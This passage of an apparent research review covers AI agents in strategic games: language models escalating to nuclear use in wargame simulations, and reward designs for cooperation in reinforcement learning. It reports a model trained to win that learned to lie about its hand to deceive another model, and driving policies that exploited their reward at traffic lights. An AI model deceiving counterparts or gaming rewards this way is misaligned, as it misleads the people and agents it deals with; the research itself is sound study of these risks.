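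*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations that rarely ended in decisive victory. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining amid severe damage. In Payne's tournament every game had a winner, partly because the rules required one even when time ran out.

The best-known earlier study also gave models goals. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 days. The prompt told each copy to consider its country's objectives but didn't tell it to win. One country wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions", and another wanted more territory. The countries therefore had conflicting aims even in the scenario the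 researchers called neutral, in which no attack had taken place. All five models they tested escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days.

Goals can't explain all of the escalation, because models reacted differently to the same prompt. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went past 125, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850. The leaders' profiles may explain some of the models' style. In his profile, one leader is unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini, playing him, wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool". But each model played both leaders over the tournament, and Payne reports that its typical behaviour was the same in both roles.

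### Asking for advice instead of playing

Models choose nuclear weapons much less often when there is no opponent to beat. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts. In the 76 situations about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

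The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. They recommended actual use in less than 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The benchmark included GPT-5.2, which made a move of 450 or higher in all of Payne's deadline games. Some of the difference arises because the benchmark's rates are per answer and Payne's are per game. His deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 20% of games of that length, still far below GPT-5.2's 100%.

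High stakes alone don't account for the gap either. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 4.2 percentage points. DeepSeek's rose the most, by 8.3 points, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. The rest of the difference may come from features that only a game has, such as a rival who keeps escalating, a running score and a final turn. It may also arise because the models were giving advice and not acting as the leader.

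The benchmark's fixed list of options probably made little difference. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, models proposed 40 alternatives. Most of these combined or qualified the listed options, and only one had a nuclear element.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs produced the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. With this much variation, a few games can easily give a misleading picture of how a model behaves.

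### Did the training text cause it?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to what models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy. Most of this writing deals with threats, resolve and deterrence, and much less of it covers how to end a nuclear war after a limited exchange or how to live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats, while officials express their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record would therefore overestimate how willing leaders are to use them.

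Rivera and colleagues had proposed a similar hypothesis. Their study includes a relevant comparison because one model they tested, GPT-4-Base, had learned from text but had not been trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The table shows the results in the neutral scenario. Each action is worth between −2 points (de-escalation) and 60 points (nuclear), and the escalation score is the average of the countries' daily totals.

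| | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| Claude 2 | Under 0.1% | 0% | 4.8 |

The base model launched nuclear strikes far more often than the other models. GPT-3.5 still had a slightly higher overall escalation score, partly because it took about twice as many actions. So further training greatly reduced nuclear strikes, but it didn't make every model peaceful.

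This is weaker evidence than it looks that models learn to escalate from text. Two of the 27 available actions were nuclear strikes, so a model that picked actions at random would choose one 7.4% of the time, very close to the base model's 7.1%. The base model justified one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." A model that had learned the logic of deterrence would presumably give a better reason. The base model may have been bad at the task, and it also received a shorter prompt, without the record of past actions.

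Changing the language gives a better test because the rules and goals stay the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional countries compete for a resource, and the only one with nuclear weapons wins immediately if it launches them. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. This difference might come from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons or from differences in how developers trained the models to behave in each language, but it can't come from the goal.

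The country a model advises also makes a difference. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The researchers read a small sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models were evidently drawing on training data about each country. Real countries do have different policies, so this doesn't make the advice wrong.

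### Differences between developers

Models that learned from much the same public writing behave differently in simpler games, which is some evidence against writing on strategy being the main cause of escalation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports on 25 models from seven developers that played 38 games with the same rules and payoffs for everyone. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

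Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano but rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. Changes in each company's training are a plausible cause, but companies don't publish enough about their data and methods to rule out others.

These models were not generally risk-seeking. Twenty of the 25 scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking based on four games, two of them versions of Chicken. The games labeled moves with neutral letters and included no story about rival nations. The study planned to test the effect of assigning different goals but did not do so on a large scale, so it is unclear whether telling the models to win would have made them take more risks.

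A model's behaviour in one kind of game is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 4.6 and the models most closely related to it cooperated more than any others, but Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model from the same company, escalated steadily in Payne's crises. Models can also change their behaviour abruptly when they know which turn is the last, as GPT-5.2 did. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

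Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. He thinks this training set a high threshold for escalation, which the model could still cross when defeat loomed. Even when GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, it limited them to military targets. Payne acknowledges that he can't prove his explanation without access to OpenAI's training.

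### How to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose testing one fixed version of a model in one scenario. Some runs would give the players a goal, and others would let them set their own. Within each group, some players would choose moves from a list and others would describe their own. League and Dawson estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. The experiment would show how much the goal and the list each affect that model's escalation, but not what the model had learned from its training text or what a reward for winning would add.

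To test those explanations, researchers would need a model whose training they control. They could start with three copies of an open base model and train each further on the same amount of text. The first copy's text would be about nuclear threats and deterrence, the second's about de-escalation and ending wars, and the third's about an unrelated subject. The researchers would then train all three copies to be assistants in the same way.

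The researchers would next make four versions of each copy. One would get no practice in the crisis game. The other three would train on it for the same length of time, each with a different value of λ (−1, 0 or 1), as in the experiment with Deal or No Deal. The payoffs would have to include a large loss for both sides in a nuclear war, because otherwise a self-interested agent would have no more reason for caution than a rivalrous one.

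Finally, every version would face the same opponents in a new crisis, once with an instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms and once without. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Cause of escalation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Escalation rises with the instruction, whatever the text or reward |
| Training text | The three copies differ even without practice in the game or an assigned goal |
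| Reward | Agents trained at λ = −1 escalate more than the others, even without an assigned goal |

This makes 24 combinations of text, reward and instruction. Distinguishing a 10% rate of nuclear use from a 20% rate takes about 200 games per combination by the usual statistical standards, or 4,800 in all. League and Dawson point out that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours. Training would take longer, since researchers would have to repeat it several times.

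Varying all three together matters because the causes may depend on one another. A model could learn a great deal about nuclear threats from its training data but use none of it until someone tells it to win. It would then look dangerous only in tests that assign that goal, and researchers who ran only those tests might blame the instruction for behavior the model had learned from its training data.

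## Which rewards teach agents to compromise?

One way to teach an agent to compromise is to reward it partly for what the other player gets. Another is to keep a selfish or competitive reward and add a penalty for one kind of harm, such as a collision. Both can prevent crashes in Chicken, but they lead to different behaviour towards a rival who would give way.

### Sharing the other player's payoff

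Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested prosocial agents (λ = 1) in the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose to hunt a stag or gather mushrooms. If both hunt, each gets 2. A gatherer always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets less because the stag gores them. So each player prefers to hunt only if the other does too.

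If a lone hunter loses 2 points, a self-interested agent should hunt only if its partner hunts at least 75% of the time. For a prosocial agent the threshold is 37.5%, because hunting also spares its partner that loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that caring about the partner's payoff widens the range of starting beliefs from which two learners end up hunting together, even if only one of them is prosocial. In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A developer who cares only about their own agent's payoff can therefore gain by making it prosocial, as long as the partner can learn.

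The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. When five agents each played with all the others, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort by any player determined everyone's result, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

Chicken is harder because the players disagree about which outcome is best. A prosocial agent always yields, since λ is above 0.5, and a self-interested rival learns to hold. The prosocial agent then gets 1 point and its rival gets 4. Two developers choosing rewards for their agents would face these payoffs, if two self-interested agents play the mixed equilibrium:

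| | Second agent prosocial | Second agent self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent prosocial** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First agent self-interested** | 4, 1 | 2.75, 2.75 |

The developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better with a self-interested agent whatever the other chooses, although both would prefer two prosocial agents to two self-interested ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise caution that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in games other than Stag Hunts.

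### Guilt and envy

An agent that dislikes unequal results might resist exploitation better. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a reward from behavioural economics. With two players, it is:

reward = own payoff − α × (points behind) − β × (points ahead)

The weight α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt. In the original Chicken table, holding against a driver who yields is worth 4 − 3β, so an agent with β above 1/3 prefers to yield too. Yielding to a driver who holds is worth 1 − 3α, which is less than the crash payoff of −6 if α is above 7/3, so the agent would rather crash than yield.

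Guilt alone therefore produces an agent that always yields, and enough envy alone produces one that always holds. An agent with enough of both does what it expects its rival to do. It resembles the partner strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it risks a crash by refusing to be exploited. With α = 3 and β = 0.5, it yields only if it expects its rival to hold less than 20% of the time. A preference for equality alone can't rule out a crash, because a crash leaves both drivers equally badly off.

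Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy in two games where five agents each earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. An agent can also give up 1 point to make another lose 50. Self-interested agents did badly in both games.

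Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned up while the others picked apples. But this worked only when most of the group felt guilt, and the researchers describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

Envy worked better in Harvest, where even one envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining those who picked too many, though the fines took much of the group's reward. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because punishing an agent for picking apples doesn't teach it to clean.

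In a simpler test, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it when their neighbour was richer, although this gained them no apples. This resembles the spite that Macé and colleagues worry about, except that here the designers built it directly into the reward. Whether such a reward encourages compromise depends on whether the agent's best way to reduce inequality is to share, to punish or to destroy.

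### Populations with mixed preferences

If everyone cares only about others, nobody wants to be the one who benefits. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in Cleanup and a version of Harvest. They gave each agent a target angle, θ, for how rewards should be split:

reward = own payoff − w × |θ − actual angle|

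The actual angle is the arctangent of the other players' average payoff divided by the agent's own. A target of 0° favors outcomes where the agent gets everything, 45° favors equal shares, and 90° favors outcomes where the others get everything. The weight w sets how much this preference counts.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In some populations all agents shared one target, while in others the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The equality score ranges from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all agents get the same amount.

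| Population | Total, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In the fully altruistic populations, most agents worked for the others and a few specialised in collecting the apples. The total reward was high in Harvest, but a small minority received most of it. Across all the populations, the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in the rest (27.8 versus 15.8 in Harvest, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup).

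McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the comparison doesn't isolate diversity's effect. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, and the study had no uniform population at that angle. At 45°, the one average that both kinds of population shared, mixing made little difference. The results could mean that strong but incomplete concern for others works best, whether or not agents differ in how much they have.

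### Racing without crashing

Training an agent to want its opponents to do well would defeat the purpose of a race. Sony faced this problem when it trained Gran Turismo Sophy to play the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent had to beat expert drivers without ramming them, and human stewards would penalise it for reckless contact.

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward. The main part was progress along the track. With this alone, the agent would sometimes follow a fast opponent instead of risking a pass. The researchers therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it, which works like a reward with λ = −1. They also added three penalties for collisions:

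| Penalty | When it applied | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | Every contact with another car, whoever was at fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end | The agent hit a car in front | Grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | Contact that was probably the agent's fault, on the fastest track only | Fixed |

The researchers first tried to penalise the agent according to blame. The more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the agent seemed to stewards and test drivers, so they chose to penalise every collision. The payoffs in Chicken with λ = −1 suggest one possible reason. Yielding to a driver who holds earns −3 and a collision earns 0, so a collision penalty has to exceed 3 before yielding is better. If the agent expects to be blamed for only half of its collisions, the penalty has to exceed 6, and if it learns to cause collisions that others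 are blamed for, no penalty is large enough.

Too strong a penalty caused the opposite problem. On the fastest track, raising the penalty for any collision made the agent "very timid", so the researchers added the separate penalty for unsporting contact. They explain in replies to referees, published in Nature's *Peer Review File*, that an agent penalized too heavily becomes afraid to pass and gives up its line to get out of an opponent's way. In a race in July 2021, Sophy slowed down and moved over to let a human driver through. The human team won that event by 86 points to 70.

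Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. By then the researchers had also enlarged its network and changed its training scenarios and opponents, so we can't tell from the result how much the rewards contributed. Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact on the last track.

Sophy's training opponents also affected how aggressively it drove. It became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. Training only against copies of itself was not enough either, because people brake earlier and less predictably, so Sophy would have hit them from behind. To choose the final agent, a committee reviewed the best of thousands of saved policies, and test drivers raced against the finalists. Sophy's sportsmanship therefore came partly from human selection and not only from its reward.

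A collision penalty makes an agent avoid crashes without giving it any interest in what its rival wants. The difference shows in its best moves in Chicken:

| Reward | If the rival yields | If the rival holds |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Hold | Yield |
| Lead, with a collision penalty above 3 | Hold | Yield |
| Own payoff plus the rival's | Yield | Yield |
| Own payoff with guilt (β above 1/3) | Yield | Yield |
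| Own payoff with envy (α above 7/3) | Hold | Hold |
| Own payoff with both | Yield | Hold |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver holds with a probability of 3 divided by the penalty, so raising the penalty from 6 to 30 lowers that probability from 50% to 10%. But however large the penalty is, an agent will still hold if it is sure that its rival will yield. Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty for sellers who end a negotiation without a deal has the same limitation. It gives the seller a reason to avoid an impasse, but no reason to leave the buyer a larger share.

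### Giving way in traffic

Compromise requires less concern for others in ordinary driving than in racing, because ordinary drivers gain little from being ahead and lose a great deal in a crash. Even a self-interested driver has a good reason to give way to someone who won't.

Agents can learn to compromise by practising with one another. VentureBeat's *Apple researchers train AI drivers to merge lanes in a simulated environment* describes an early project in which drivers learned to yield, overtake and use signal lights as researchers gradually added more varied agents to the traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes self-play on a far larger scale, with 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and no human data. It reports that the resulting policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents and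 beat earlier systems in scenarios recorded from real traffic.

However, a driving policy that has practised only with considerate partners may come to depend on them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies that learned to drive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using ideas from the larger project. They crossed intersections without collisions in the test scenarios, but relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also ignored stop signs and found ways to exploit the reward at traffic lights.

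More varied practice and a little human data both reduced collisions in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). Driving agents trained on 100 maps had collisions in 34.6% of tests with cars controlled by a standard traffic model. Adding 30 minutes of human driving as a guide cut this to 22.4%, and three hours helped slightly less. With 50,000 maps and no human data, the rate was 7.6%, and the trained agent was at fault in half of those collisions.

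### Rewarding a fair bargain

In a negotiation, the designer can favor deals that are good for both sides by basing the reward on the product of their gains over having no deal, as in the Nash bargaining solution. A deal worth 10 to one side and 1 to the other has a larger total than one worth 5 to each, but a smaller product (10 compared with 25). An impasse has a product of zero, so any deal that benefits both sides earns a higher reward.

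Rewarding an agent directly with the product of both players' gains over no deal would leave it as exploitable as a prosocial agent. In Chicken, if a crash counts as no deal, the product is 9 × 9 = 81 when both drivers yield, 7 × 10 = 70 when one does and 0 when neither does. An agent rewarded with the product would always yield, and a self-interested rival would learn not to.

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the idea less directly. Each new agent learns to maximise its own payoff against opponents drawn from a growing collection of policies. The Nash product helps determine which opponents it meets and how often, so fairness influences its training without being part of its reward. In Deal or No Deal, the best agents reached about the same combined payoff with people as people reached with one another.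 This suggests that an agent can learn to make mutually beneficial deals without being rewarded for the other side's gains, if it practises with partners who make such deals.

### Moral rewards for language models

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. The utilitarian reward was the two players' total payoff, equivalent to λ = 1. The deontological (duty-based) reward penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Some of the learned strategies carried over to other simple games, and moral training could also undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier.

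With the usual payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian agent cooperates even with a partner who always defects, because the players' combined payoff is 5 if it cooperates and 2 if it doesn't. An agent that combines its own payoff with the duty can defend itself. If the penalty for violating the duty is above 2 points, the agent cooperates with a partner who keeps cooperating and defects against one who keeps defecting, much like tit-for-tat.

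In Chicken, the same combined reward no longer protects the agent from a rival who always holds. A penalty of more than 1 point for holding against a driver who has just yielded makes the agent yield to considerate rivals. But a rival who always holds never triggers the penalty, so the agent's own payoff favours yielding, which gives it 1 instead of −6. The penalty discourages only one kind of betrayal, and the agent's behaviour otherwise depends on the game.

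*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains GPT-4o to copy the best choices of an imaginary player instead of learning from rewards by trial and error. One such player is purely selfish, while another, *homo moralis*, also gives some weight to what it would earn if its opponent made the same choice. In Chicken, each player earns 3 if both yield and −6 if both hold, so a weight of just over 10% is enough to make *homo moralis* yield to a driver who yields. It also yields to a driver who holds, so it too can be exploited. According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), earlier studies showed that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

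A further risk is that a model may carry behaviour it learned under one game's rewards into a game with different rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, answering defection with defection is a sensible defence, because mutual defection still earns each player 1 point. If a model learned that habit there and then played Chicken against a rival who always holds, the two would crash in almost every round.

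## Can self-interested agents learn to cooperate with other learners?

Developers can keep an agent's reward selfish (λ = 0), rather than rewarding it for what its partner gets, and try to encourage cooperation by changing how it learns, whom it practises with or what agreements the rules allow. Changing none of these is risky because ordinary training can reduce cooperation that a language model already shows.

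### How language models learn to be greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, rewarding each copy for its own payoff over ten rounds. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, disguised by calling the moves A and B. Every model initially scored above 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection, but its score fell towards that level during training.

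The researchers also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They send each other a message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests.

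When the high-value player asks for all ten coins, the players earn 100 and 0 if the low-value player asks for none, or 50 and 5 if the low-value player also asks for ten. The greedy request therefore gains the low-value player 5 points and lowers the other player's score by 50. The roles change at random, so two players who always leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each, while two who always ask for everything average 27.5. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins, and ended up at the lower average.

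This behavior is greedy but isn't brinkmanship, because players in Trust-and-Split still get coins when both ask for everything. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, incompatible claims leave both players with nothing, so even a selfish agent has a reason to moderate its demands.

Training against a fixed opponent also led to dishonesty. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which made it appear to hold the winning hand. In one published example, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted the claim.

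### Advantage Alignment

To prevent the slide into greed, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. It is much cheaper to compute than LOLA. An agent's advantage in a round is how much better it does from that round onwards than it would on average. Ordinary training reinforces a move if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this credit instead:

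credit for round t = A(t) + βγ × [γA(t−1) + γ²A(t−2) + …] × B(t)

Here A is the agent's advantage and B is the other player's. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count for more, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in square brackets measures how well the earlier rounds went for the agent. Training reinforces moves that help the other player if those rounds went well, and discourages such moves if they went badly.

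For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent's advantages were 0.5 in round 1 and 1 in round 2. The sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.305, and multiplying it by βγ gives about 1.17. In round 3, the agent makes a concession with an advantage of −1 for itself and 2 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage the concession, but here its credit is −1 + 1.17 × 2 = 1.35, so training reinforces it. The table also shows a greedy move with the opposite effects, and what happens if the first two advantages are −0.5 and −1.

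| Move in round 3 | Ordinary credit | Credit after good rounds | Credit after bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | −1 | 1.35 | −3.35 |
| Greedy move | 1 | −1.35 | 3.35 |

The effect resembles a weight λ that depends on history, here 1.17 after good rounds and −1.17 after bad ones. The agent is still acting selfishly. The method assumes that the partner tends to choose moves that bring it high rewards, so when a partner's move helps the agent, the agent benefits from rewarding that move because the partner is then more likely to repeat it.

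Duque and colleagues trained agents that learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They also proved that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it won't push agents away from one they have reached. This includes bad equilibria, such as mutual defection or, in Chicken, one driver always yielding to the other.

With language models, the method recovered much of the lost cooperation. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for three versions of the same Qwen model:

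| Training | With a copy | With the prosocial agent | With the greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Total payoff (prosocial) | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

The greedy agent earned 50.6 when paired with the prosocial agent but only 30.0 when paired with the agent trained with Advantage Alignment. The Advantage Alignment agent wasn't especially generous, though. When paired with the prosocial agent, it earned 44.9 while the prosocial agent earned 37.1.

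The average of 41.6 includes two training runs, out of eight, that produced greedy agents. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero without changing the rest of the method, every run produced greedy agents, so the added term was essential.

The method also needed tuning. The researchers used a β of 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β was too large, agents could raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The same settings failed in all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, and its messages became malformed.

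### Building in reciprocity

A designer can also program reciprocity and train only the policies that the agent switches between. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained two policies in self-play, one cooperative and one selfish. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy and tracks how much its partner has gained by defecting. When the total passes a limit, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then returns to cooperation.

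In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects once gains 2 points but loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows, so two rounds of punishment leave it worse off than if it had cooperated throughout. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a selfish learner could learn to cooperate by playing against an agent that punishes defection this way. The agent doesn't have to discover retaliation through its own learning, so the method depends less on a lucky training run.

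The approach suits Chicken less well because it relies on the selfish policy to punish the partner. In Chicken, selfish self-play usually produces one agent that holds and one that yields. If the designer keeps the yielding policy, switching to it does not punish the partner. Switching to the holding policy does, but the two agents crash until the partner backs down.

The agent must also recognise cooperation. If its partner has a different idea of a fair split, the agent can wrongly conclude that the partner is cheating, as happened with the agents that learned separate standards of fairness.

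### Practising with varied partners

Agents can also learn reciprocity without a special formula or a built-in punishment if they have to work out whom they are playing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, which could remember the whole game, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Without being told which kind of partner it had, each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had a randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

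These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that practised only with another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that trained with the same mixture of partners but received a label identifying each one. Training with a variety of partners was therefore not enough, and the agents also had to infer each partner's strategy from its moves.

The researchers explain this through extortion, which they examined in stages:

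| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| An agent plays only fixed strategies | It learns to identify each strategy and adapt to it within a game |
| A new agent plays a frozen copy of that agent | It learns to extort the copy, which adapts by cooperating more |
| Two extortioners play each other | Each pushes the other towards cooperation |

The last result is surprising because when two of Press and Dyson's extortioners play each other, both end up defecting permanently. Their strategies are fixed, whereas these agents adapt during the game, so each gives in to the other's pressure by cooperating more. An agent given a label doesn't need to adapt, so the other learner can't influence it.

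The final stage was less dependable with one of the two learning algorithms. Extortioners trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection. The experiment also used only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving in to extortion means cooperating. In Chicken, two agents that pressure each other crash until at least one gives in. The M-FOS agents had very few crashes, but their training method was different.

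An agent that predicts its partner's behavior well may also learn to accommodate a selfish one. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent called HOP in the Snowdrift game, a four-player version of Chicken. When a player clears a snowdrift, all four gain 6 points, and those who cleared it split a loss of 4 points. Each player would prefer the others to do the work, but clearing a drift alone still earns 2 points, which is better than leaving it.

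HOP estimates each partner's goal and updates the estimate after every move. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance that a partner is heading for a snowdrift and a 20% chance that the partner is free-riding. The partner then takes a step that an agent heading for a snowdrift would take 10% of the time and a free-rider would take 60% of the time. The chance that the partner is heading for a snowdrift falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. HOP then uses its estimates to simulate possible futures and picks the move with the highest expected reward for itself.

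Four copies of HOP came close to the best possible average of 30 points. Against three free-riders, HOP scored 0.55 on a scale where the weakest method scored 0 and a reference agent scored 1, while the next best method scored 0.38. But the free-riders never cleared any drifts, so HOP could earn points only by clearing them itself, and each drift it cleared gave it 2 points and each free-rider 6. Its higher score therefore means that it cleared more drifts than the other methods did. Clearing them is the sensible response to partners that will never yield, but it gives those partners no reason to change.

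### Contracts

Reciprocity takes time to work because an agent can respond only after its partner has moved. An enforceable contract binds agents before they move. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony et al., 2020) studies contracts in games where two players can gain by forming an alliance against a third.

In their game Matching, three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three match, each gets 1/3. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. Suppose the third player always chooses 0. The other two then face this game:

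| | Second chooses 1 | Second chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses 1** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| **First chooses 0** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The two players do best together by both choosing 1. But choosing 0 is never worse for a player than choosing 1, and it is better if the partner also chooses 0. Self-interested learners therefore settled on 0 and got 1/3 each. A contract that binds both to choose 1 would raise each player's payoff to 1/2. Hughes and colleagues let learning agents propose and accept contracts in a simple model of economic competition, and these agents did better than agents that couldn't.

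In Matching, the alliance reduces the third player's payoff from 1/3 to 0. A contract can therefore help agents cooperate against someone else, as alliances do in Diplomacy. A contract also needs an enforcer. Hughes and colleagues extended their method to contracts that agents enforce by punishing violations, but then the agents must again be willing to carry out threats.

Contracts have a further problem in Chicken. Two drivers could agree to yield and get 3 each, but a driver who thinks the other will yield anyway expects to get 4 by driving straight. If both drivers expect this, both will refuse to sign, and they will crash.

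### Redirecting threats

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that avoids this dispute. It leaves every player at least as well off as the original game would have, no matter how that game would have gone, so the players don't have to agree on who would have yielded. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. One kind uses a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten something the owner doesn't care about.

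The example in Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, involves two competitors, Alice and Bob. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a market. Bob instructs his agent to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly as seriously, so Alice can threaten to burn her money instead. Suppose the market is worth $500 to either of them, and the advertising would cost Bob $1,000:

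| | Alice threatens advertising | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
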